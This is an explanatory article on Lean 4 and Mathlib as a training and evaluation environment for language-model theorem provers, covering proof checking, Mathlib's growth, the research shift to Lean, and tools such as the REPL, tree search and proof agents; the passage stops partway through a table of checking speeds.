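# Lean 4 and Mathlib as a training and evaluation environment for language-model theorem provers

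## What Lean 4 and Mathlib are

Lean 4 is a programming language and a proof assistant. People write mathematical statements and proofs in it as code, and Lean checks them mechanically. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of formal mathematics. A language model can use both to write a proof, which Lean then accepts or rejects, so researchers use them to provide a training signal and to test what a model can prove.

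Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean at Microsoft in 2013. He persuaded the company to make the software open source (Hales, 2026, *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*). Lean 4, a rewrite, followed in 2021, and a nonprofit, the Lean FRO, now develops it. Other proof assistants include Isabelle, Mizar and Rocq (called Coq until 2025).

In the talk *Introduction to Mathlib*, Mathlib developer Rothgang (2026) distinguishes Lean from LaTeX, which typesets mathematics without checking it, and from Sage and Mathematica, which compute answers but do not build proofs. Lean is also not an AI, although people can build AI provers on top of it.

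### Statements as types, proofs as terms

In Lean, every expression has a type, which determines how it can combine with other expressions. The expression `2 + 2` has the type `Nat`, the natural numbers. A function that adds 3 to a natural number has the type `Nat → Nat`. Statements are also expressions. For example, `2 + 2 = 4` has the type `Prop`, short for proposition.

In Lean, a proposition is also a type, and proving a proposition `P` means writing an expression, or term, of type `P`. *Mathematics in Lean*, a textbook by Jeremy Avigad and Patrick Massot, gives the short example of `rfl` (for reflexivity), which is a term of type `2 + 2 = 4` and therefore a proof that 2 + 2 = 4.

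The logical connectives fit the same scheme. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. A proof of "for every x, p(x)" is a function that takes an x and returns a proof of p(x). A proof of "there exists an x with p(x)" is a pair consisting of a particular x, called the witness, and a proof that p holds for it.

The lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* use the statement `(P → Q) → P → Q` as an exercise. One proof is the term `fun f p => f p`, a function that takes `f` and `p` and applies `f` to `p`. A program can check this proof by checking types. `f` has type `P → Q` and `p` has type `P`, which is the type of argument `f` takes, so `f p` has type `Q` and the whole function has the type in the statement. The check doesn't depend on what `P` and `Q` are about. The term `fun f p => p f` would fail because `p` is not a function.

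Checking a proof is therefore type checking, the same operation many programming languages perform before running a program. Another lecture in the series, *A general introduction to type theory*, traces the idea to Church, Curry, Howard and de Bruijn. Type checking in Lean can also involve calculation. For example, `rfl` proves `2 + 3 = 5` because both sides reduce to the same number when the checker unfolds the definition of addition.

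### One theorem, from statement to verdict

Few people write proofs of any length directly as terms. They write tactics, commands that transform the current proof state, which consists of the hypotheses available and the goals still to be proved at that point. The example here is the theorem that the sum of two even natural numbers is even. The definition and the statement follow *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, the tutorial on the Lean site, with the proof in tactic form:

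```lean
def IsEven (a : Nat) : Prop := ∃ b, a = 2 * b

theorem even_plus_even (a b : Nat)
    (h1 : IsEven a) (h2 : IsEven b) : IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1
  obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2
  exists w1 + w2
  rw [hw1]
  rw [hw2]
  rw [Nat.mul_add]
```

The first line defines a number as even if it is twice some number `b`. The part of the theorem before `:=` is the formal statement. It introduces two natural numbers, then two hypotheses named `h1` and `h2`, and gives the conclusion after the colon. The word `by` opens the list of tactics. The proof state changes as follows.

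| After this tactic | Hypotheses | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | `h1 : IsEven a`, `h2 : IsEven b` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨w1, hw1⟩ := h1` | `h2 : IsEven b`, `hw1 : a = 2 * w1` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `obtain ⟨w2, hw2⟩ := h2` | `hw1 : a = 2 * w1`, `hw2 : b = 2 * w2` | `IsEven (a + b)` |
| `exists w1 + w2` | as before | `a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
| `rw [hw1]` | as before | `2 * w1 + b = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
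| `rw [hw2]` | as before | `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 + w2)` |
| `rw [Nat.mul_add]` | | no goals left |

(The proof state also lists the numbers `a` and `b`, and `w1` and `w2` once they appear.)

A proof that `a` is even is a pair, which `obtain` splits into a number `w1` and the fact that `a` is twice `w1`. The second line does the same for `b`. The tactic `exists` then supplies the witness for the conclusion, which leaves an equation to prove. Each `rw`, for "rewrite", replaces the left side of a known equation with its right side. The last one uses `Nat.mul_add`, the theorem in Lean's own library that a(b + c) = ab + ac. After that rewrite the two sides of the goal are identical, so `rw` closes it by reflexivity. An existing definition or theorem that a proof uses, as this one uses `Nat.mul_add`, is called a premise.

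The only line that takes any thought is `exists w1 + w2`. If someone wrote `exists w1 * w2` instead, Lean would accept the line, since `w1 * w2` is also a natural number, but the proof would fail three lines later. The goal would then be `2 * w1 + 2 * w2 = 2 * (w1 * w2)`, which contains no product of a number with a sum, so `rw [Nat.mul_add]` would stop with an error. The error would include a location and a proof state, which give much more information than a report that the proof is wrong.

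When all the tactics succeed, they leave behind a term. In outline it has this shape:

```lean
Exists.elim h1 (fun w1 hw1 =>
  Exists.elim h2 (fun w2 hw2 =>
    Exists.intro (w1 + w2) (... a proof of a + b = 2 * (w1 + w2) ...)))
```

Lean passes this term to its kernel, the small part of the system that makes the final check on whether a proof is valid. The kernel computes the term's type from the types of its parts and compares the result with the formal statement. Here the two match, so Lean records `even_plus_even` as a theorem that later proofs can cite, and the editor shows two blue check marks beside it.

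Mathlib defines n as even if n = r + r for some r, which differs slightly from the tutorial's definition. The getting-started guide from ZIB (2024), a Berlin research institute, uses Mathlib's definition to prove the same theorem for integers. The proof follows the same plan but needs different rewrites at the end. It is also unnecessary, because the library search command `exact?` returns a one-line proof that uses a theorem already in Mathlib.

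### The elaborator and the kernel

The text a user types is far shorter than the term the kernel checks. The elaborator, which is much larger than the kernel, turns the text into that term by expanding notation, filling in whatever the user left out, and running the tactics.

An example from the tutorial on the Lean site shows how much the elaborator fills in. Let `g` be a function of two natural numbers, and let `hg` be the fact that g(0, 0) = 0. Four different theorems follow from `hg`, each stating that some x satisfies one of these equations: g(x, x) = x, g(x, 0) = x, g(0, 0) = x, and g(x, x) = 0. The same short text, `⟨0, hg⟩`, proves all four. For each theorem, the elaborator uses the statement to infer which zeros in `hg` the variable x should replace, then writes out a different explicit term, in which even the numeral 0 becomes an expression with several parts.

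The Lean language reference describes the kernel as a small type checker for Lean's core theory that receives terms only after inference is complete. The kernel must check every new definition and theorem before the elaborator can add it to those Lean already accepts.

Under this division of labour, a tactic may be full of bugs, but if it produces an invalid term, the kernel rejects it. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who write their own checkers, concludes that users can ignore possible bugs in the proof search and trust only the kernel. The same argument applies when a language model does the searching. The kernel can still have errors, which is one reason developers have written independent kernels. Several of these accept the whole of Mathlib in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*.

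### Sorry and axioms

In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. *Mathematics in Lean* states Fermat's Last Theorem with `sorry` as its proof, and the file compiles with a warning. An author can use `sorry` to set out the steps of a long argument first and prove them later in any order. Any formally stated theorem can also be set as an exercise, with `sorry` in place of the proof for a person or a model to replace.

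`sorry` relies on an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Anyone can declare an axiom, and Lean cannot check whether it is true. The Lean reference manual illustrates the danger with an axiom that asserts `False`, from which a one-line proof of 2 = 5 follows. The kernel accepts the proof because 2 = 5 does follow from that axiom.

Ordinary Mathlib proofs depend on at most three standard axioms. Under `propext`, two propositions are equal if each implies the other. `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in the quotient, as when 1 and 13 become the same hour on a 12-hour clock. `Classical.choice` produces an element of any nonempty type. The three axioms together imply the law of excluded middle, which most mathematicians use without comment.

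The command `#print axioms`, followed by a theorem's name, lists every axiom the theorem depends on, including those its premises depend on. The blue check marks can mislead because they appear beside a theorem with a complete proof even if that proof cites another theorem whose proof is `sorry`. In that case, `#print axioms` lists `sorryAx`, the axiom behind `sorry`, as the Lean manual's chapter on validating proofs explains.

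Lean can accept a proof of the wrong formal statement. If the definition of `IsEven` used `a = b` instead of `a = 2 * b`, every number would count as even, and Lean would still accept a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even. As Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, a Lean certificate shows that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that the statement means what its author thinks.

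### Mathlib

Lean by itself contains only basic mathematics. In 2017 Mario Carneiro, a graduate student of Avigad's, and Johannes Hölzl used parts of Lean's core library to start a separate mathematics library, which became Mathlib. Contributors wrote the early versions in Lean 3, whose code Lean 4 cannot read, so the library had to be ported. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program made a rough translation and volunteers repaired it by hand. Starting in autumn 2022, they ported about a dozen files a day for ten months, around a million lines in total.

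The library has more than doubled since. Van Doorn (2025) announced in *2 million* that it had passed 2 million lines on October 28, 2025, and another community member replied that over 300,000 of those lines were said to be blank. By October 2026, Hales counted nearly 300,000 theorems, over 100,000 definitions and 2.5 million lines, from more than 700 contributors. Rothgang gave similar figures in August, 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions, but cautioned that Lean generates many of them automatically. The counts are therefore a rough guide to how much mathematics the library holds.

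People review every contribution before it enters Mathlib. The kernel checks the proofs, but not whether a definition is useful, whether a theorem is as general as it could be, or whether anyone will be able to find it. Baanen and colleagues give such design questions as a main reason for mandatory review, along with the training it provides for new contributors. Anyone may comment on a proposed change, a group of 32 experienced reviewers can recommend it, and only the 28 maintainers can accept it. Most of the maintainers have other jobs, and in 2025 about 1,500 proposals were open at once, so the rules on AI are strict. Contributors must disclose any use of AI and may not use it to write comments. In August 2026, Rothgang judged that AI-generated code did not yet meet the library's standard. Large AI-written libraries have therefore developed outside Mathlib and build on it.

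Reviewers also push for generality, which can surprise readers who know the subject from textbooks. Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space, because a vector space is a special case of a module. It has no "algebraic variety" either, only schemes with extra properties, and its definition of a manifold is more general than any textbook's, according to Rothgang. A person or language model has to know these conventions to state a textbook theorem in Lean.

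Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that Mathlib covers most of undergraduate mathematics, a substantial part of graduate mathematics and selected research topics. Coverage is uneven. Baanen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that Isabelle's archive still had the strongest complex analysis library. The 28 people who formalized Carleson's theorem on the convergence of Fourier series had to write 35,000 to 40,000 lines of new Lean, including many basics of harmonic analysis that would suit Mathlib. Rothgang named two well-known theorems about rotations of the circle, Denjoy's and that of Herman and Yoccoz, that as far as he knew nobody had formalized in any system. Computer science and physics have their own Lean libraries, and Mathlib's members disagree about how far it should extend into such fields, partly because someone has to review whatever is added.

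Mathlib also changes constantly. Maintainers rename theorems, generalize them and move them between files, and a new version of Lean appears every month. When a theorem is renamed, the old name still works for several months, with a warning that points to the new one. After that, a proof that uses the old name no longer compiles, even if its mathematics is sound, so projects usually fix the version of Mathlib they depend on. Whether a model's proof compiles also depends on the version of Mathlib used to check it.

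### How a language model is trained and sampled

A language model is a neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or symbols) and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. In pretraining, developers adjust the network's very large set of numerical parameters over an enormous collection of text and code to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Fine-tuning continues this on a smaller, chosen collection, such as proof states paired with the tactics that Mathlib authors used there. Reinforcement learning uses scores instead of example answers. A program or a person scores what the model writes, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can be whether Lean accepts a proof.

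To generate text, a computer repeatedly draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities and appends it to the text. This process is called sampling, and its temperature setting controls how often it picks a token other than the most likely one. Sampling is random, so the same model can write different proofs of the same theorem. Given `even_plus_even`, it might write `exists w1 * w2` on one run and fail, then write `exists w1 + w2` on the next and succeed. Lean can check each attempt automatically, so researchers often sample many attempts per theorem and count the theorem as proved if any of them passes. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of attempts per theorem.

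## Why most research on language-model provers moved to Lean

This kind of training and sampling can be done with any proof assistant, since all of them can accept or reject a proof. Most early research on machine-learned provers used other systems, but by 2025 Lean was the usual choice, partly because of how it works and partly because of the library and users it already had when researchers began to build provers on language models.

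### Early provers in other systems

*GamePad* (2018) connected machine learning to Rocq, then called Coq. People had already used this mature system to prove the Feit–Thompson theorem in group theory and verify CompCert, a C compiler. Bansal, Loos and colleagues at Google chose HOL Light for *HOList* (2019) because a team had spent over 20 person-years using it to formalize the proof of the Kepler conjecture on sphere packing. That work and HOL Light's own library gave them 29,462 theorems. They knew of no comprehensive coverage of fundamental mathematics in Isabelle, HOL4 or Lean.

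In *Learning to Prove Theorems via Interacting with Proof Assistants*, Yang and Deng (2019) introduced CoqGym, a dataset of 71,000 proofs from 123 separate Rocq projects. They had to leave out projects that needed a different version of Rocq or a missing dependency, and modify Rocq to read out its proof states. Their model proved 12.2% of the test theorems, or 30.0% when combined with conventional automated provers.

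These early models chose tactics from a short list or assembled them from a simplified grammar. They could not write arbitrary new expressions, such as the witness `w1 + w2` in the proof about even numbers. Language models can write such expressions. *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020), from OpenAI, introduced GPT-f, a language-model prover for a system called Metamath. Every step in Metamath cites an earlier theorem and substitutes expressions for its variables. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, the model can cite the transitivity of equality, but it has to come up with the middle term 4 + 1 itself.

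Polu and Sutskever chose Metamath for convenience. A Metamath checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code, and a goal plus the list of earlier theorems fully describes the state of a proof. Their model, GPT-f, proved 56.22% of held-out theorems from Metamath's main library, compared with 21.16% for the previous best system. They expected the same method to work in Lean, Rocq or HOL Light.

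In *Proof Artifact Co-training for Theorem Proving with Language Models*, Han, Rute and colleagues (2021) applied the method to Lean 3. They built LeanStep, the first dataset of tactic proofs from Lean, and software for running a model against Lean. Because human-written tactics were scarce, they also made training tasks from the full proof terms, such as predicting a hidden part of a term. The share of held-out Mathlib theorems that the model proved rose from 32% to 48%.

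*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (Polu, Han and colleagues at OpenAI, 2022) then added expert iteration, repeated rounds of sampling proofs, keeping those Lean accepts and training on them. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta, 2022) used both systems, and in Lean it raised the best score on a set of competition problems from 31% to 42%.

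### Reasons that concern Lean's design

The first reason OpenAI's researchers gave for leaving Metamath was Lean's high-level tactics, which typically make a proof ten times shorter. Zheng, Han and Polu (2021) had already run a nearly controlled test of this advantage in *MiniF2F*, applying GPT-f's method to the same 244 problems in both systems, with comparable computing power for training and the same amount for testing.

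| System | Prover | Average steps in the proofs found | Problems proved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metamath | GPT-f | 20.3 | 1.3% |
| Lean 3 | GPT-f | 2.5 | 24.6% |
| Lean 3 | 17 fixed tactics, no language model | 1.8 | 18.0% |

Most of the gap seems to come from Lean's automation, since a search in Lean that tried 17 tactics without a language model beat the model in Metamath by a wide margin. The model in Lean guided that automation. For example, Lean's tactic `nlinarith`, which handles inequalities, can't prove unaided that ab ≤ 1 if a² + b² = 2. It succeeded when the model supplied a few extra facts, including that (a − b)² is never negative. The comparison between Lean and Metamath is imperfect because the two models also learned from different libraries.

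Proof length gives Lean an advantage over Metamath, but not over Rocq or HOL Light. Polu and Sutskever estimate that a Metamath proof is 10 to 20 times as long as the ordinary mathematical text, while a proof in Rocq, HOL Light or Lean is about 1 to 3 times as long.

Another reason is that people write Lean's tactics in Lean itself, whereas Rocq users usually write theirs in a separate tactic language. Han and colleagues used this to write their whole proof search in Lean. Within a year, Polu and colleagues had moved the search back out, because Lean 3 was not designed to coordinate work across a cluster of computers and every change to the search meant more programming in Lean. Their replacement, lean-gym, is a small program that passes tactics and proof states back and forth as text. Writing tactics in Lean surely helps the people who extend its automation, but no experiment shows that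 it makes a language model better at proving theorems.

Lean also had drawbacks that Metamath did not. Lample and colleagues found that Lean needed more computing power. They also had to call the kernel after every tactic, because tactics sometimes produced invalid proofs. They built a third, much simpler environment just for prototyping.

### Reasons that concern Lean's head start

Han and colleagues praised Mathlib for its "monolithic, unified organization". Yang and Deng's trouble with 123 projects shows why this matters. When everything compiles together, a researcher can extract all of it at once, and any theorem can serve as a premise for a later one. But when researchers were switching to Lean, its library was neither the only unified one nor the largest. Metamath's main library was also a single collection, of about 38,000 proofs, and Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs held more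 than 200,000 theorems in 2022, when Lample and colleagues counted 27,000 in Mathlib.

Mathlib grew from 140 contributors in early 2021 to over 700 by October 2026. Polu and colleagues said they chose Lean partly because mathematicians had used it to define perfectoid spaces, a recent concept in geometry, and to check a difficult theorem by the Fields medallist Peter Scholze. Hales calls Lean the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians. A growing library also supplies new theorems for testing. Han and colleagues tried their model on thousands of theorems that contributors had added after the training data was collected, and it proved 37% of them.

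This community grew partly out of a design decision. According to June 2026 slides by Lean's developers, the project focused from the start on classical logic, the kind most mathematicians use, and worked with Avigad on a mathematical library. The rest of the community's growth came from accumulated work, which another system could in principle have attracted.

Shared tools and benchmarks then reinforced the choice. A group that works in Lean can reuse software such as LeanDojo, a toolkit for extracting data from Lean and running models against it, and can compare its scores with earlier ones. The June 2026 slides report over 250,000 installations of Lean's editor extension and more than 9,000 GitHub repositories that depend on Lean. They also quote the citation for a 2025 software award from the ACM, the main professional society for computing, which describes Lean as "the de facto choice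 for AI-based systems of mathematical reasoning". Lean's developers have an interest in showing high figures, and installations are not the same as active users, but the shift toward Lean is clear.

Lean's popularity makes it harder to compare with other proof assistants. *Growing an Agent/Prover Interface* (2026) describes a set of tools for AI agents working in Rocq and a copy of those tools for Lean. On 60 university competition problems in Lean, the copied tools saved money and time but, unlike in Rocq, did not help the model prove more than it could with plain access to the compiler. A popular existing set of Lean tools did better. The model, Anthropic's Sonnet, may have been trained on Lean solutions to these problems from GitHub and on the popular tools. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns more generally that a success rate depends on the library, the automation, the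 interface and the budget as well as the model.

### The move from Lean 3 to Lean 4

The head start nearly broke in the middle. While volunteers ported Mathlib to Lean 4, research groups faced a bill of their own. LeanStep collected its data through Lean 3's parser and compiler, and lean-gym was a Lean 3 program, so neither worked with the new version. Proofs that models had learned from were in the old syntax. In Lean 3, a short proof of the inequality above looks like this:

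```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 :=
begin
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
end
```

In Lean 4, `by` replaces `begin` and `end`:

```lean
example (a b : ℝ) (h : a^2 + b^2 = 2) : a * b ≤ 1 := by
  nlinarith [sq_nonneg (a - b)]
```

Lean 4 can reject a proof written for Lean 3 even though the mathematics is the same. Many theorem names also changed, so a model trained on Lean 3 could choose the right premise and still fail because it used the old name. To move to Lean 4, researchers had to extract new training data, translate benchmark statements and retrain their models.

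Researchers could have switched to another system when Lean 4 broke their Lean 3 tools, but most stayed with Lean. The port had preserved Mathlib, which would have taken the most work to replace, and tools like lean-gym took much less work to rebuild. This suggests that researchers stayed more for the library and its contributors than for the early software.

### What Isabelle and Rocq offer

Isabelle's main attraction is Sledgehammer. When a user calls it on a goal, Sledgehammer selects hundreds of possibly relevant theorems, translates them and the goal into a simpler logic, and runs several automated provers. If one finds a proof, Sledgehammer uses the theorems that proof relied on to rebuild it inside Isabelle, whose kernel checks it.

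Jiang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Thor*, used Isabelle's Sledgehammer to make up for language models' difficulty with premises. In their tests, only 1.9% of the steps that a model wrote with premises advanced the proof, compared with 28.2% of steps without premises. They trained the model to output a special marker wherever Sledgehammer could finish the goal. This raised the success rate on theorems from Isabelle's libraries from 39% to 57%, while Sledgehammer alone proved 25.7%.

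With one attempt per problem, Thor proved 29.9% of the competition problems that OpenAI had used, slightly more than the 29.6% that Polu and colleagues had reached in Lean, and it used far less computation. *Draft, Sketch, and Prove* (2022) extended Thor's way of dividing the work between a language model and automated provers. The model turned an informal proof into an outline in Isabelle, and the provers filled in the steps. As of 2022, Isabelle was at least as good as Lean for building a prover, so Lean's rise is hard to explain by early results alone. Lean has since gained stronger automation, including `grind`, a tactic modelled on the kind of solver that Sledgehammer calls.

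Isabelle and HOL Light also have a simpler foundation. HOL Light's trusted core is about 400 lines long, and Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, has criticized the large kernels of other systems.

Rocq's strength is software verification, and *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification* (2025) describes it as one of the most commonly used proof assistants for that purpose. Lean is catching up. Its developers cite a verified privacy library that Amazon has deployed and Microsoft's work on its main cryptographic library. They acknowledge that a standard method, which turns a program and its specification into a list of theorems to prove, has scaled badly in both Rocq and Lean, and they are rewriting part of Lean's tactic framework to fix this.

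Models also do not always get better results in Lean, despite its popularity. *MATP-BENCH* (2025) tested models on problems that combine text with images. They proved 4.71% of the problems in Isabelle, a similar share in Lean 4, and significantly more in Rocq. The models tested were much weaker than current ones, so the ranking may have changed.

### Topology without Lean

The strongest evidence that the choice of proof assistant now matters less is Urban (2026), *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*. Urban had an AI agent running on ChatGPT 5.2 formalize much of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* in Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. Models had little Megalodon code to learn from. Urban gave the agent a basic library of sets and numbers with most of its proofs removed, plus a file of working rules. A script resent the same prompt whenever the agent stopped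 for a minute.

Between December 22, 2025 and January 4, 2026, the agent wrote about 130,000 lines. The subscription cost about $100 for those two weeks, but the same usage would have cost far more at list prices. Urban concluded that formalization by AI may become easy and common "regardless of which proof assistant is used".

The sparse library did slow the agent down. The textbook's proof of the Tietze extension theorem, which extends a continuous function from a closed set to the whole space, uses an infinite sum of functions, but the theory behind such sums comes eight sections later in the book. The agent spent almost four hours writing out the terms of the sum one by one, up to the twelfth, before it formalized the missing theory. The finished proof has 10,369 lines. Many other theorems in the project still had gaps.

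Urban and three co-authors then repeated the experiment in Isabelle. In *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026) report 85,472 lines with no gaps after 24 active days. The main Tietze proof has 324 lines, but the whole section, with its supporting lemmas, has 3,597. They credit Isabelle's library and Sledgehammer, but the proof assistant doesn't explain the whole difference from the Megalodon project. A newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the second half of the Isabelle work, and the Megalodon project also included exercises.

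Isabelle's automation also caused trouble, because a single call to a general-purpose tactic could search for minutes without result, and the agent kept making such calls. Bryant and colleagues eventually banned these calls and had the agent write each outline with `sorry` at every step, then let Sledgehammer fill the gaps. The agent still needed more human supervision with Isabelle than with Megalodon.

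These experiments show that a capable model can formalize a textbook without Mathlib and with little prior exposure to the proof assistant, but neither included Lean for comparison. The choice of proof assistant still affects how long the proofs are, how much remains unproved and how easily others can reuse the result. A group that wants to build on Mathlib or compare its prover with published scores still has good reason to use Lean. Anthropic and OpenAI both used it in September 2026, for Fermat's Last Theorem and for a result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

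## Connecting a language model to Lean

A language model only produces text, so a separate program is needed to pass text between the model and Lean. The program puts a theorem or proof state into the model's prompt, samples an answer, extracts the Lean code and sends it to a running copy of Lean. Lean elaborates and checks the code, then returns a list of messages. The program can then record a verdict, draw another sample or add the messages to the next prompt.

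The usual channel is the Lean REPL (read-eval-print loop), which Morrison (2023), in *REPL for Lean 4*, announced as "primitive". It exchanges short messages in JSON, a common data format:

```json
{"cmd": "import Mathlib"}
{"env": 0}
{"cmd": "example : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl", "env": 0}
{"env": 1}
```

The program writes the first and third lines, and Lean replies with the second and fourth. Each `env` number stands for everything Lean has accepted up to that point. The program can therefore load Mathlib once and start thousands of proofs from environment 0. If the code contains errors, the reply lists the text and position of each one. For every `sorry`, it gives the goal at that point and a number for the proof state, as Reservoir's *A read-eval-print-loop for Lean 4* explains. (Reservoir is Lean's package index.)

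Researchers use this channel in three ways, which differ mainly in how much the model writes before Lean checks it.

### One tactic at a time

Here the model receives a proof state and proposes one tactic. Lean runs the tactic and returns the next state. LeanDojo's *Getting Started* guide has a small theorem that a + b + c = a + c + b, which could lead to the following exchange:

| Tactic | Applied to | Lean's answer |
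|---|---|---|
| `rw [add_comm b]` | state 0: `a + b + c = a + c + b` | error: no instance of the pattern `b + ?m` |
| `rw [add_assoc]` | state 0 | state 1: `a + (b + c) = a + c + b` |
| `rw [add_comm b]` | state 1 | state 2: `a + (c + b) = a + c + b` |
| `rw [add_assoc]` | state 2 | state 3: no goals |

The first tactic fails because it needs a sum that starts with `b`, and state 0 has none. (`?m` stands for any expression.) State 0 is still available after the error, so the program tries another tactic from it, `add_assoc`, which regroups the terms. The first tactic then works.

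A program can organize these attempts as a tree search. It samples several tactics for a state, runs them all, keeps the resulting states and chooses which one to extend next. *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026) uses a model with a billion parameters to propose six tactics per state and estimate how much of the proof remains. The program uses this estimate to help choose the next state. It discards any tactic that leads back to an earlier goal, which in one run removed 18% of the otherwise valid tactics.

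Some tactics split a goal into several. For example, to prove that nm = 0 exactly when n = 0 or m = 0, a prover can consider separately the cases where each number is or isn't zero, which gives four goals. Most tactics work only on the first goal in a list, so a search that keeps the four together must finish them in order. *LeanTree* (Kripner, Šustr and Straka, 2025) introduces a tool, built on top of the REPL, that separates the goals so the search can work on them in any order or in parallel.

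Goals can't always be solved separately, because they may share an unknown. One way to prove 2 ≤ 5 is to find a number ?m with 2 ≤ ?m and ?m ≤ 5. Choosing 7 for ?m solves the first goal but makes the second impossible. LeanTree detects such shared unknowns and keeps the affected goals together. *Pantograph* (2024), another interface for tree search, also tracks them and lets the search program choose which goal to work on.

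Pantograph can also run part of a `calc` block, Lean's notation for a chain of equations. If the goal is a + b = b + c and the model writes only the first step, a + b = a + a, Pantograph returns the remaining goal a + a = b + c. The original LeanDojo could run such a block only as a whole.

### Whole-proof generation with a single check

In whole-proof generation, the model writes the complete proof in one output and Lean checks it once. Any language model that can write Lean can do this without special training data or search software. But the model has to predict how each tactic changes the proof state without feedback from Lean.

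Milikic, Bamas and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs*, show a failed attempt at a competition problem. The task is to prove that x = 5 for a real number x, given the hypothesis `h : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10`. With shorter names, the attempt contains these lines:

```lean
have h1 : 3 / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
rw [h1] at h
```

Lean accepts the first line but rejects the second with the error "did not find instance of the pattern in the target expression", followed by `3 / 2 / 3`. This is confusing because `h` visibly contains that expression. The error occurs because `h1` never mentions x, so Lean reads its numbers as natural numbers. Natural-number division rounds down, so both sides of `h1` are 0 and the equation is true. The same symbols in `h` stand for real numbers, so the rewrite finds no match.

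If the program checks the attempt only once, it records a failure and moves on to the next sample, even though one type annotation would have fixed the proof.

This arrangement mainly requires checking many files quickly. *Kimina Lean Server* (Dos Santos, de Saxcé and colleagues, 2025) runs a pool of REPLs that already have Mathlib loaded. The server sends each proof to an idle REPL with the right imports and returns Lean's messages. On request, it also returns each tactic with the goals before and after it.

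LeanDojo-v2 (Hsiang, George and colleagues, 2026) is a Python library that supports both tree search and whole-proof generation. It combines the original LeanDojo's data extraction with tools for training a model and running it on unproved theorems. Given the address of a Lean repository and the name of a model, the library extracts the repository's proofs, fine-tunes the model on pairs of proof states and tactics, and then tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. It uses Pantograph for tree search. It can also call large models over the internet, so users don't have to run them themselves. The library suits a mathematician with a specialized project better than a laboratory that needs millions of checks.

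### Agents that edit, search and try again

An agent is a language model in a loop with tools. It can write to a file, ask for the proof state at some line, search Mathlib, compile, and use the errors in its next attempt. Given the error message above, an agent could repair the proof by marking the first 3 as a real number:

```lean
example (x : ℝ) (h : 3 / 2 / 3 = x / 10) : x = 5 := by
  have h1 : (3 : ℝ) / 2 / 3 = 1 / 2 := by norm_num
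  rw [h1] at h
  linarith
```

The rewrite now turns `h` into 1/2 = x/10, and `linarith`, a tactic for linear arithmetic, finishes the proof.

*LAMP* (Srinivasan and Patawar, 2026) gives a detailed example of this loop, tested on 90 theorems about sequences of symbols, a subject missing from Mathlib. A planner chooses a strategy and names useful lemmas. A builder then writes the tactics, and can look up the exact goal, search Mathlib or consult a catalogue of the new definitions. The program first searches the text for `sorry`, then sends the proof to a REPL with a 30-second limit. Errors go back to the builder, which gets three attempts per plan, and the planner may produce up to three plans. If the error is an unknown name, the program reloads the library's source code and keeps the plan.

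With the general-purpose model Kimi K2.6, LAMP proved 96.7% of the 90 theorems. Without the tools it proved 84.4%, and Kimi K2.6 outside the loop proved 58.9%. The planning and retries seem to have helped more than the tools overall. On the 17 hardest theorems, though, the tools raised the success rate from 47.1% to 88.2%. Srinivasan and Patawar wrote both the library and the test, and one of the theorems turned out to be false.

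Agents can also break a failed proof into pieces. Xin, Schneidman and colleagues (2026), in *AXLE*, demonstrate this with tools from the company Axiom Math. The theorem states that the greatest common divisor of 2m + 1 and 2n + 1 divides 2(m − n). A model wrote a proof with two intermediate steps, which did not compile, and the agent handled it as follows:

1. A tool turned each intermediate step into a separate lemma, with `sorry` as its proof.
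2. The model proved the first lemma, that the divisor divides the difference of the two numbers, with a one-line proof from existing theorems.
3. A repair tool proved the second, an arithmetic identity, with `grind` and no further call to the model.
4. Another tool merged the pieces, and a final check confirmed that the file proved the original statement.

Many agents get their information from Lean's language server, the program that supplies errors and goals to a code editor. The server suits people better than software because every request must give a cursor position in a file. Newer tools wrap these requests in simpler commands, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect models to tools. One of them, lean-lsp-mcp, can also send several candidate tactics to the REPL, according to its source code on Glama, a directory of MCP tools. Lean Beam, a preview project,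 tries tactics at a chosen place in a saved file without changing the file, according to its page on Reservoir. Its developers plan to distribute it with Lean.

Checks during proof search can be lenient as long as the final check is strict. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), an agent can postpone parts of a proof while it searches, but the finished file has to pass a fresh check.

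### Speed, memory and time limits

Loading Mathlib takes several seconds, often longer than checking a short proof. Xin and colleagues compared three ways to check the same 5,000 AI-written proofs on a machine with 8 virtual processors. Dos Santos and colleagues measured larger pools on other proofs, as did Milikic and colleagues.

| Setup | Proofs | Median time per proof | Checks per second |
|---|---|---|---|
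| New Lean process each time, 8 processors | 5,000 competition proofs | 5.14 s | 1.03 |
| AXLE, Mathlib preloaded, 8 processors | same | 1.05 s | 2.09 |
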